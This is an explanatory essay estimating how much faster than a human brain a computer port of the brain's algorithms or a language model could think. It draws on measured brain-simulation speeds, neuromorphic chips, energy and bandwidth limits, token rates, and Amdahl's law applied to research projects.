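Here f is the share of the original time that the machine cannot shorten, and n is the speed-up of the rest. If a machine does 99.9% of the brain's work a million times faster but the remaining 0.1% no faster, the overall speed-up is only about 1,000. Adding chips may even increase the waiting time. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains that for processors to communicate quickly, the number of connections between them must grow faster than the number of processors.

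These corrections give a rough estimate for the cluster of 100,000 H100s. Suppose a spike takes at least a millisecond to affect a neuron on another chip. Each chip can then simulate a millisecond by itself before it exchanges spikes with the others. With 10¹⁴ synapses and an average of one spike a second, about a million spikes arrive at each chip's synapses in that time. If each synaptic strength takes up one byte, the delays are:

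| Task for each simulated millisecond | Microseconds |
|---|---|
| Operations that must follow one another | 0.02 |
| Fetching a million synaptic strengths | 0.4 |
| Sending signals 100 metres | 0.5 |
| Switches and software | 2 |
| Total | about 2.9 |

The port would run about 340 times faster than the brain. If the builders put neighbouring neurons on the same chip, so that only connections with delays of 5 milliseconds or more ran between chips, it would run around 1,000 times faster. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the neurons are very simple and don't learn, and that the work is divided perfectly among the chips. In practice, the human-sized network mentioned earlier ran slower than real time.

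Better hardware could raise these figures considerably, since most of the delay comes from switches and software. But a million-fold speed-up would need a different kind of machine, because a millisecond of brain time would last only a nanosecond, and a signal in an optical cable travels just 20 centimetres in that time.

### Traffic between brain regions

A port's speed also depends on how much data its connections can carry. In 2011, Cannell estimated that about 100 gigabits a second flow through the brain's white matter, the bundles of long fibres that connect its regions. A single modern network cable can carry that much, but a brain running a million times faster would need 100 petabits (10¹⁷ bits) a second. Cannell called this requirement staggering, though he hoped that optical connections on chips would eventually meet it.

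The fastest links on an H100 carry about 7 terabits a second in total, so 100 petabits a second would fully occupy the links of about 14,000 chips. A port might need much more bandwidth than this, because a computer network usually has to send the address of the neuron that fired. The brain doesn't need to send addresses, since each nerve fibre always leads to the same place. Distinguishing 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, so if Cannell's estimate counts each spike as one bit, the real traffic could be 37 times larger.

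At 10,000 times the brain's speed, traffic between regions would be one petabit a second without addresses and 37 petabits with them. In theory, a cluster of 100,000 chips has enough capacity for either. This traffic is therefore a serious obstacle to a million-fold speed-up, but probably not to a 10,000-fold one. The estimate doesn't include the much shorter connections within each region, which builders would have to keep on the same chip as far as possible.

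### How efficient the brain is

A faster machine also produces more heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, the minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is a very small unit of energy that physicists use for single particles.

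Yudkowsky argues that the brain is nowhere near this limit. Each time a neuron fires, it has to pump thousands of ions back across the membrane of every stretch of axon and dendrite. He estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, which Cannell published in 2023, quotes this estimate and calls Yudkowsky "completely out of his depth". Cannell thinks the brain is close to the limit for the job it does. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* summarises his claim as one about practical computers that run on 10 watts.

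Much of the disagreement is about how much energy one synaptic operation requires. If the brain uses 10 watts for 10¹⁴ operations a second, each takes about 600,000 eV. Cannell treats an operation as a multiplication with 8-bit precision in an analogue device. He calculates that the device needs about 100,000 electric charges to keep the result distinguishable from noise. On this basis, the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He adds a similar amount for sending signals along the brain's wiring. The real brain would then use 5 to 50 times this combined minimum.

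*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil, disputes each part of this calculation. Cannell's method gives about 6,000 eV for one analogue multiplication, but multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could in principle take less than 0.32 eV. By that standard, the brain uses about 2 million times the minimum. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

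Cannell answers that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of each signal as heat. He says reversible computers could recover much of it, but hardly anyone is working on them, and they may never be practical. He is probably right about the near future. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that physicists in Wolpert's field regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter. Still, a limit set by what engineers can build is much weaker than one set by the laws of physics.

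Cannell's figures for wires drew the most criticism. He models a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which must spend energy to copy a bit to the next. This gives a minimum of about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) to send a bit one millimetre. One critic checked the figure against an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable, which loses 0.906 watts of a 1-watt input as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. That is less than 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under Cannell's minimum.

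In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes explains why real chips nevertheless come close to Cannell's figure. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire can carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chip makers use the higher voltage for both. Because the energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, the wires use up to a million times more energy than they need to. Byrnes lists several ways to close the gap, such as tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches, but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

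The prize organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had given a talk on Cannell's views. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he writes that the debate made him much more sceptical and that the tile model is probably invalid, though he still considers many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He gave prizes to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and two others, partly with Cannell's money. The physicist Jess Riedel had taken a similar view of the basic physics in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), and thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

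The critics have the stronger argument about physics. But Cannell's more modest claim, that engineers would find it hard to build a conventional 10-watt computer much better than a brain, may well be true.

### Energy per thought

A port could be fast even if Cannell is right about efficiency. He calculates that a machine as efficient as the brain would use 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. The faster machine also finishes sooner, completing a year of thinking in 32 seconds at a million times the brain's speed. A year of thinking therefore takes about 88 kilowatt-hours at any of these speeds, as much electricity as a household might use in a week or two.

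Cannell explains the brain's slowness as a way of saving energy. A large, slow brain made better use of an animal's limited energy than a small, fast one. He estimates that transistors could still switch about a thousand times faster than neurons if they ran at the brain's very low voltages. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* compared birds with jet planes, writing that a bird may use less energy per mile, but the plane is faster and carries passengers.

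Efficiency matters more for existing chips, because they spend so much energy moving data. Cannell estimates that a GPU-based machine would use almost 3,000 joules to read all of a brain's synaptic strengths once from memory chips 3 centimetres away. Doing this 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts, 30,000 times what he allows for the brain. At 10,000 times normal speed, it would take 3 gigawatts, about the output of three nuclear reactors. Better software could save more power than most improvements in hardware. By the same method, an event-driven program that read one byte for each of 10¹⁴ spikes a second would need only about 24 megawatts for the same speed-up.

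Heat also limits how small the machine can be. Cannell calculates that a brain-sized object giving off 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the sun. The builders would have to spread the machine out, so its signals would have to travel farther. The table shows both requirements for a machine as efficient as the brain.

| Speed-up | Time allowed for a signal that takes 15 ms in the brain | Distance a signal in an optical cable covers in that time | Power |
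|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 milliseconds | 3,000 kilometres | 10 watts |
| 1,000 | 15 microseconds | 3 kilometres | 10 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 1.5 microseconds | 300 metres | 100 kilowatts |
| 1 million | 15 nanoseconds | 3 metres | 10 megawatts |

By Cannell's figures, a GPU gives off roughly a million watts per square metre of chip. At that density, a machine using 10 megawatts would need 10 square metres of chip, a sheet a little over 3 metres on each side. A million-fold speed-up is therefore just about possible if the machine matches the brain's efficiency, stores each synapse beside the circuit that uses it, and loses no time in switches. A machine ten times less efficient would need a sheet 10 metres on each side, which is too large for signals to cross in time.

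## Measured speeds of brain models and AI systems

In theory, a cluster of 100,000 H100 GPUs could run a very simplified model of the human brain about 340 times faster than a real brain. Nobody has done this, but researchers have timed many smaller or cruder models of nervous tissue. Some run faster than the tissue, in one case 10,000 times faster, but the largest and most detailed models run much slower.

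### The real-time factor

Neuroscientists describe a model's speed by its *real-time factor*, the time the computer takes divided by the time that passes in the model. At a factor of 10, the computer takes ten seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. At a factor of 0.1, it takes a tenth of a second, so the model runs ten times faster than the brain tissue it simulates.

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes running the 2024 fly brain model on 12 of Intel's neuromorphic Loihi 2 chips. The chips took 53.76 milliseconds to simulate one second of brain activity while about 20 sugar-sensing neurons were stimulated. The real-time factor (computing time divided by simulated time) was therefore about 0.054, so the model ran nearly 19 times faster than a fly's brain. The same test took 4.4 seconds with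 Brian 2, a standard simulation program that runs on ordinary processors.

The result depends heavily on how active the brain is. A Loihi 2 chip does much of its work only when spikes arrive, and in the sugar test only about 0.3% of the neurons fired at all. The team therefore also made every neuron fire at random, at rates that they could set:

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Real-time factor, Loihi 2 | Real-time factor, Brian 2 |
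|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 11.5 |
| 40 | 5.8 | 14.0 |

The chips become slower than the fly somewhere between 5 and 10 spikes a second. Their speed also depends on the time step. When the team updated the neurons every millisecond instead of every 0.1 milliseconds, the sugar test ran 81 times faster than real time, but the model's timing became coarser.

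The chips could hold the whole map partly because the model's synapses never change. One neuron receives input from 10,356 others, too many for the small memory beside each processor. Many of those inputs have the same strength, so Wang and colleagues stored each strength as one entry shared by all the inputs that had it. No neuron then needed more than 165 entries. In a brain that learns, the strengths would become different from one another, and the inputs could no longer share entries.

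A published speed factor may also be an average over a whole run. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes machines that finish every time step on schedule from machines that keep up only on average. A robot may need every step on time, but the average is enough for someone who just wants an answer sooner.

### Measurements from flies to human-sized networks

The table lists some of the best-documented cases. Most of the models use simple point neurons. An *FPGA* is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A dash marks a missing figure.

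| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Hardware | Real-time factor | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain | 140,000 | 50 million, merged into 15 million connections | Point neurons | Ordinary processor | 4.4–14 | – |
| Fly brain | 140,000 | As above | Point neurons | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.054–5.8 | – |
| Fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 25.6 million merged connections | Point neurons | One FPGA | 0.87 | – |
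| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | Point neurons | Two ordinary servers | 0.53 | 870 watts |
| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | Point neurons | One consumer graphics card | 0.27 | 260 watts |
| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | Point neurons | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 580 watts |
| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | 300 million | Point neurons | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 920 watts |
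| Cortical microcircuit, scaled down | Fewer than 77,000 | At most 43 million | Analogue neuron circuits | BrainScaleS-1, one wafer | 0.0001 | – |
| Visual areas of macaque cortex | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | Point neurons | 32 graphics processors | 15 | – |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Fugaku supercomputer | 32 or less | Up to about 30 megawatts |
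| Human-sized network | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 14,012 graphics processors | 65–119 | – |
| Human-sized network | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | LineShine supercomputer | – | – |

All the digital models that run faster than real time have fewer than 200,000 neurons. A fly's nervous system has about that many, as do one or two square millimetres of mammalian cortex.

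A single cheap chip can simulate a fly's nervous system at roughly the speed of a real one. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) fitted a model of the male fly's brain and nerve cord onto one FPGA by packing the state of each neuron into 24 bits. The chip has 42 circuits for updating neurons, each of which handles about 4,000 neurons in turn. Simulating 100 milliseconds took 87 milliseconds on average when the input was pictures of handwritten digits. A completely white image made more neurons fire, and the time rose to 108 milliseconds. Only 42% of the spikes exactly matched those of the uncompressed version, although the overall activity was almost the same.

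### The race to speed up a patch of cortex

The cortical microcircuit in the table is the field's standard speed test. The model, published in 2014, includes all the neurons and synapses beneath a square millimetre of cortex. At first, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 later timings of the same network.

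In 2018 the fastest simulation ran on a single graphics processor and took 1.8 times as long as the brain activity it simulated. SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine made of many small, low-power processors, took 20 times as long that year. A year later it reached real time with the same type of chip, mainly because its programmers had found a better way to divide the work. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) then reported that an ordinary server could run the simulation faster than real time. In 2023 neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 FPGAs, reached 20 times the speed of living tissue.

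Senk and colleagues also give the energy each machine uses per synaptic event (the arrival of one spike at one synapse). The network has about 960 million of these events per simulated second. Each takes 48 nanojoules on neuroAIx, for a total of 46 joules. NeuroAIx simulates that second in 0.05 seconds, so it draws about 920 watts. The other power figures for the full microcircuit come from the same calculation. An event in living tissue takes between 19 and 760 femtojoules, so neuroAIx uses at least 63,000 times as much energy per event as a brain.

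Going much faster will be hard on graphics processors. GeNN, one of the fastest simulation programs for them, has to start four separate tasks for every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. Each start takes at least about 2.5 microseconds, so the four together take at least about 10. This prevents GeNN from running much more than 10 times faster than real time, however fast the chip does arithmetic. At 100 times real time, a step would last one microsecond, and a message over a modern network link takes about half a microsecond. Senk and colleagues still consider a hundredfold speed-up plausible for FPGAs and SpiNNaker-like machines built with newer chip technology. That is a hundredth of the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

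Simulating the microcircuit is also easier than porting a brain's algorithms to a computer. The microcircuit's connections are random, and a simulation passes the test if its firing rates and correlations look statistically right. According to Senk and colleagues, replacing all the synaptic strengths with averages leaves the correlations unchanged. A machine could therefore pass this test without preserving the strengths of particular synapses, on which a person's knowledge of chemistry presumably depends.

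### Larger networks

Simulations slow down when modellers connect many such patches. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 32 areas of macaque cortex involved in vision, with one graphics processor for each area. The average real-time factor was 15, compared with 1.8 for the microcircuit on a single processor of the same type. Each macaque area has about two and a half times as many synapses as the microcircuit, which explains part of the difference. Communication between areas probably explains much of the rest, though the two teams also used different software.

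The mouse cortex model shows how adding biological detail slows a simulation. Rin Kuriyama and colleagues presented it in November 2025. It covers 86 brain regions, according to the Allen Institute, which supplied much of the data, and tracks the voltage in hundreds of compartments of each neuron. It ran on most of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that draws about 30 megawatts at full load. GeekWire (2025) reports that simulating a second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, said that models this detailed, even much smaller ones, commonly run thousands of times slower than real time.

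The model runs at a thirtieth of the speed of a mouse's brain and cannot do what a mouse does. Arkhipov told GeekWire that it lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators and detailed input from the senses. He thinks a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but he was talking about feasibility, not speed or accuracy.

The fastest measured simulations of a network the size of a human brain come from Wenlian Lu's team. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that one second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Earlier record runs were slower. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that a network of 1.86 billion neurons on Japan's K computer took 2,482 seconds per simulated second.

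Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, point out that the neurons in Lu's model were simplified and all of one kind. They say the model has roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, but by their own estimate that the brain has a quadrillion, it has only about a twentieth. They expect that adding learning and realistic dendrites would require much more computation. They also note that many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months, so simulations for studying them would ideally run much faster than real time.

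Lu's result is a check on the earlier estimate for 100,000 H100s. In his network, at 7 spikes a second, about 24 million spikes reach the synapses on each chip per simulated millisecond. If each spike requires one byte from memory and a chip can read a trillion bytes a second, which was typical for chips of this kind, fetching the data takes 24 microseconds. Cables and switches add about 2.5 microseconds, so the network should run almost 40 times faster than a brain. It ran 65 times slower than a brain, which is about 2,500 times slower than this calculation predicts.

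Some of that gap is avoidable. Memory chips deliver data in blocks, so a program that needs one scattered byte has to fetch many others with it, and every processor has to wait for the busiest one. Better software can help a lot, as SpiNNaker's twentyfold improvement in a year shows. But the comparison is a good reason to treat calculated speed-ups, including the figure of 340, as upper limits that working programs may fall far short of.

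In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe the largest simulation so far. It had 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They report that the main computation took a little under 50 minutes, but not how much brain activity it covered, so its real-time factor can't be calculated. The program sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1% of the processors' theoretical maximum. The mouse model used less than 2% of Fugaku's rated speed. In both cases the processors could do far more arithmetic than the simulation was able to use, which is consistent with Zanichelli and colleagues' view that moving data is the main constraint.

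When Feng's team quadrupled the number of machines from 4,608 to 18,432, the whole-brain simulation ran about 3.8 times faster. A network half the size scaled less well, because each machine then had too little computation to keep it busy while it communicated with the others. Anyone trying to make one mind much faster by adding machines would face this problem.

The wiring within and between small regions of the model is random, following statistics from brain scans. The program can therefore save memory by regenerating synapses when it needs them, as Izhikevich's 2005 simulation did, but a port could not do this. The synapses also never change through learning, because Feng and colleagues judged that there was too little biological evidence to choose realistic learning rules for a whole brain.

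Golosio and colleagues' program stores each synapse. They estimate that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, has enough memory for the program to handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but the largest network they ran had 230 million neurons.

### Accelerated analogue chips

The most direct evidence for a large speed-up comes from analogue chips. Such a chip contains a small circuit whose voltage obeys the same equation as a neuron's, so it does not have to calculate the voltage step by step, as a digital computer does.

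A neuron's membrane stores electric charge, as a capacitor does, and the charge leaks out through channels in the membrane. Without input, the voltage v returns to its resting value V₀ according to

dv/dt = −(v − V₀) / τ, with τ = C / g

Here C is the capacitance, the charge the membrane stores per volt, and g is the conductance, a measure of how easily the charge leaks out. The ratio C/g is the *time constant*, τ. A larger τ means the voltage changes more slowly.

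Suppose a neuron has a capacitance of 200 picofarads and a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens. Its time constant is (200 × 10⁻¹²) ÷ (10 × 10⁻⁹) = 0.02 seconds, or 20 milliseconds, the value in the fly model. A chip designer can use a capacitor of 2 picofarads and a leak of 100 nanosiemens. The capacitance is 100 times smaller and the leak 10 times larger, so the time constant is 20 microseconds. The voltage follows the same curve as in the neuron, 1,000 times faster.

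The rest of the circuit imitates the cell's other parts. When a spike arrives, a synapse circuit sends in a pulse of current whose size depends on a stored strength. When the voltage reaches a threshold, another circuit sends out a digital spike and resets the capacitor. Each neuron has its own hardware, so all of them work at once and, unlike a shared processor, do not slow down when the network becomes more active.

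BrainScaleS, a series of machines from Heidelberg University, works this way. *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System with Hybrid Plasticity*, published by Christian Pehle and colleagues in 2022, describes a chip with 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapses that runs about 1,000 times faster than biology. The chip also has small digital processors that can change synapse strengths while the network runs, so learning speeds up too.

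Timo Wunderlich and colleagues showed in 2019 that a prototype chip with 32 neurons could learn a simplified version of the video game Pong. The chip adjusted its synapses after each success or failure. The game also ran on the chip, because a real ball would have moved far too slowly for the neurons. This brain-like learning process ran much faster than it could in living cells, though the task was tiny and the network was not a copy of any animal's.

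An older machine, BrainScaleS-1, is faster still. Its makers leave 384 chips joined on one silicon disc, or *wafer*, instead of cutting them apart. The wafer has 196,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses. It ran a version of the cortical microcircuit with a real-time factor of 0.0001, which is 10,000 times faster than real time. Each synaptic event used less than 12 nanojoules, a quarter of what neuroAIx uses.

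But the modellers had to shrink and alter the microcircuit to fit it onto the wafer. The full model has seven times as many synapses as the wafer, and its neurons have more inputs than one neuron circuit can accept. The modellers therefore used fewer neurons, joined several circuits to make each neuron, and replaced the model's synapses with a type that the hardware could imitate. Because of these changes, Senk and colleagues leave the result out of their main comparison.

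Size is the most serious limit. Each circuit on BrainScaleS-2 accepts 256 inputs, so a neuron with 10,000 synapses would take up 40 circuits, and a chip could hold only 12 such neurons. Each chip has 131,072 synapses, so 100 trillion synapses would require more than 760 million chips, or about 2.3 million wafers like those of BrainScaleS-1.

The chips also give up precision. BrainScaleS-2 stores each synaptic strength as a 6-bit number, which allows only 64 values. Circuits with the same design behave slightly differently because of manufacturing differences, so engineers have to calibrate them. Electrical noise also makes two runs of the same experiment differ. Brains cope with noisy and uneven parts, so a network that learns on the chip may adapt to these flaws. The flaws are more of a problem for a copied brain, because its synaptic strengths suited the original neurons.

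Analogue chips are also less flexible than digital models. A programmer can add a new chemical signal to a digital model with a few lines of code, but on an analogue chip the equation for each signal is built into the circuit. If the chip lacks the necessary circuit, someone has to design a new chip or hand the job to a digital processor, which may not keep up. An analogue network also cannot pause to wait for data, because its voltages keep changing.

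Every delay in the model also has to shrink along with the time constant. At 10,000 times normal speed, the fly model's synaptic delay of 1.8 milliseconds becomes 0.18 microseconds. A signal can easily cross a wafer in that time, but the switches in a large cluster may take ten times as long. A human-sized machine made of thousands or millions of wafers would therefore run into the same communication limits as today's digital computers.

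Accelerated chips show that premise 5 is true of simple neurons in small networks. They can run the equations for these neurons, and even a learning rule, thousands of times faster than cells do. No one has yet shown this for a circuit that thinks, or for neurons with the chemistry that Cao and Chirimuuta consider important.

### How fast language models write

Trained language models already do useful intellectual work, so we can measure how fast computers do such work, not just how fast they solve the equations of a brain model. The speed of language models shows how fast current hardware can be when it runs a procedure that suits it, though these models are not ports of the brain's algorithms.

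A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. To write, the model passes all the text so far through its layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model cannot simply write several at once.

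To generate each token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and runs on a single H100, which can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.14 milliseconds, and the chip spends the rest of the time waiting for data.

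The operator can use that waiting time to serve other people. Once the chip has read a weight, it can apply that weight to the text of 50 users in turn. Each user still gets up to 48 tokens a second, so the chip produces up to 2,400 in total. At about 150 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and beyond that everyone's text slows down. Long conversations lower the limit, because the chip also has to read stored data about each one. A company that wants to sell as many tokens as possible will therefore accept higher latency, while a customer in a hurry has to pay for a chip that serves fewer people.

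Engineers can generate a single text faster by spreading the model's weights over several chips, which read their shares at the same time. They can also keep the weights in memory beside the arithmetic circuits, as neuromorphic chips do with synapses. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the predictions before the first wrong one, so predictable passages go faster.

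Most large commercial models in 2025 wrote between about 50 and 200 tokens a second for each user. In May 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Llama 4 Maverick writing over 2,500 tokens a second on specialised chips made by Cerebras. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips.

### Comparing tokens with human thought

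People speak at about 150 words a minute. In a 2019 review of reading studies, Marc Brysbaert found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 4,500 words a minute, 30 times as fast as speech.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared human abilities by how many bits of information a person's actions convey per second. A skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so typing conveys about 10 bits a second. Experts who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorise which of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements it is in. Identifying one arrangement takes 65 bits, and the fastest solvers memorise it in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of roughly 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found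 similar rates in many other tasks and settled on 10 bits a second as a round figure for human behaviour.

If we also count one bit per character for a language model, each token carries about 4 bits.

| Tokens per second | Words per minute | Compared with silent reading | Compared with speech | Compared with 10 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,500 | 19 times | 30 times | 40 times |
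| 1,000 | 45,000 | 190 times | 300 times | 400 times |
| 2,500 | 112,500 | 470 times | 750 times | 1,000 times |

Models have a greater advantage when they read. All the words of a document are available from the start, so the model can process many of them at once. The 70-billion-weight model could in theory read a 100,000-word novel in about 20 seconds on one H100. Even if it took a minute in practice, it would be about 400 times faster than a person, who needs seven hours.

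However, these ratios are a poor measure of thinking speed, because Zheng and Meister's figure measures people's output, not the work the brain does to produce it. By their estimate, the senses take in about a billion bits a second, which the brain reduces to a few useful decisions. A mathematician who thinks silently for an hour and then writes one line would seem almost inactive if we counted only the bits in that line.

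Word output is just as misleading a measure of a model's thinking speed. Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If a problem takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, a model that writes 100 tokens a second needs more than three minutes before it can answer. A person who solves the problem in two minutes has thought faster while producing far fewer words. A model that writes fewer tokens per second may also finish sooner if it needs only 2,000 tokens for the same problem.

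A network with 80 layers that generates 100 tokens a second runs through 8,000 layers a second, one after another. A brain that takes 5 milliseconds per step can complete at most 200 steps a second. Measured in sequential steps, the network is about 40 times faster, far less than the 10 million times suggested by comparing transistors with spikes. This assumes that a layer and a step of neural activity accomplish about as much, and nobody knows whether they do.

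The fairest test is to give a person and a model the same task and time both until they reach an equally good result. Current models are much faster than people at summarising a long report, translating a chapter or drafting a routine program, but people can be quicker when a task consists of many small, familiar actions. If a model examines a screenshot and writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each click, it needs five seconds per click at 100 tokens a second, while a practised office worker may need less than one.

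## What faster thinking would achieve

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has the best-known description of what a fast mind could do. In a passage reprinted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulated person running 10,000 times faster than a brain would need only seconds to get through a book and a single afternoon to produce a doctoral thesis. At a million times normal speed, the emulation could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

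The argument's arithmetic is right. At 10,000 times normal speed, a book that takes seven hours to read would take 2.5 seconds, and four years of research would take about three and a half hours. This would suit a thesis on Kant, which needs little except reading, thinking and writing. But a biologist also has to grow cells, and faster thinking wouldn't make them grow faster. If a culture takes two days to grow, a biologist running at that speed would experience the wait as about 55 years.

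Bostrom notes that the world would seem slow to such a mind. In his example, a friend drops a teacup and the emulation watches it fall towards the carpet for several hours. (A one-metre fall would actually seem to take about 75 minutes.) Meanwhile the emulation orders a new cup, reads a couple of papers and takes a nap. The wait is pleasant for someone with other things to do, but it is a serious problem for a researcher whose next step depends on how the cup lands.

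### How much of the work is thinking

Amdahl's law applies to whole projects as well as to computers. With p for the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, and s for the speed-up of the thinking, it reads

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the time spent thinking (p) | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
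| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 10 | 909 | 9,901 |

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold speed-up. Whether a computer version of the brain's algorithms runs a thousand or a million times faster than the brain matters only for work that is almost entirely thinking.

Faster thinking could greatly shorten some mathematical projects. Suppose a mathematician needs 1,000 hours for a proof. She spends 990 of them reading, thinking and writing, and the other ten waiting for colleagues to answer questions and for a computer to finish calculations. Doing the reading, thinking and writing a million times faster would cut the project to about ten hours. A referee might then take months to check the proof, but the mathematician can avoid most of that wait by writing it in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer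 check every step.

A software team might spend 60% of its time designing, writing and correcting code, and the rest waiting for tests to run, customers to reply and managers to decide. However fast its programmers think, the team can work at most 2.5 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, discusses a similar limit on coding. If half of a team's work is unavoidable and isn't coding, faster coding can at most double the amount of code the team produces.

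Faster thinking would shorten a drug trial only slightly. Suppose researchers spend four months designing a trial and analysing the results, and 44 months recruiting patients, treating them and waiting for outcomes. Instant thinking would cut the trial from 48 months to 44, making it about 1.09 times as fast.

These estimates assume that the tools are as quick as before, but a very fast mind would also find its own computer slow. In a 2011 story, Cannell imagined a mind running a million times faster than a brain. To this mind, a workstation that does a billion steps a second seems to do only a thousand. Compiling a simple program takes about a year of the mind's time, and a gigabit internet connection feels like a dial-up modem. The mind therefore gives up engineering and becomes an author, finishing a book every 30 seconds.

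The problem is less severe at lower speeds. To a mind running at 1,000 times normal speed, the same workstation would seem about as fast as the chip in the Apple I, which people were able to program. The mind could also use many computers at once, but they would help only with work that can be divided among them, and compiling and testing usually include steps that must be done in order.

### Speeding up the thinker, the surroundings or both

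In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considers an agent that exchanges signals with an environment and asks what changes when one of them runs faster.

Hutter imagines emulated people living in a virtual world. If the people and their world speed up by the same factor, the people can't tell, unless they have a window on the real world, which would appear to slow down. This would solve the problem of the falling teacup, because a virtual cup's fall can speed up along with its owner's thinking. But Hutter notes that some things, such as discovering new physics, would be harder or impossible in a virtual world. The inhabitants can work out what follows from the rules their programmers supplied, but not whether those rules are true anywhere else.

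If the agent speeds up but its environment does not, it has more time to think about each thing it observes. Hutter expects its decisions to be better reasoned, but it gets less information per unit of subjective time. There may be a limit to how much the extra thought helps. A doctor could spend a subjective year thinking about one blood test and still learn less than she would from a second test.

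Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. The agent can then base each decision on more information, as long as it has enough computing power to use it. Hutter gives the example of someone who would get more done if their slow colleagues responded faster. For many projects, speeding up the environment may be cheaper than speeding up the mind. In the drug trial example, finding patients a year sooner would save three times as much time as thinking infinitely fast.

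Hutter separates speed from intelligence. In noughts and crosses, the best strategy is simple, and a player who knows it can't play better by thinking faster. In chess, a perfect player would search every line to the end of the game, which is far too much computation for any machine, so extra speed keeps helping. Most real problems are more like chess, but even there the benefit depends on having a good procedure. Hutter points out that people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster; a dog's brain running a million times faster would probably still not prove theorems.

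### One fast mind or many copies

Someone with a lot of computing power could run many minds at normal speed, which is easier than building one fast mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares the two using the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one person at normal speed would.

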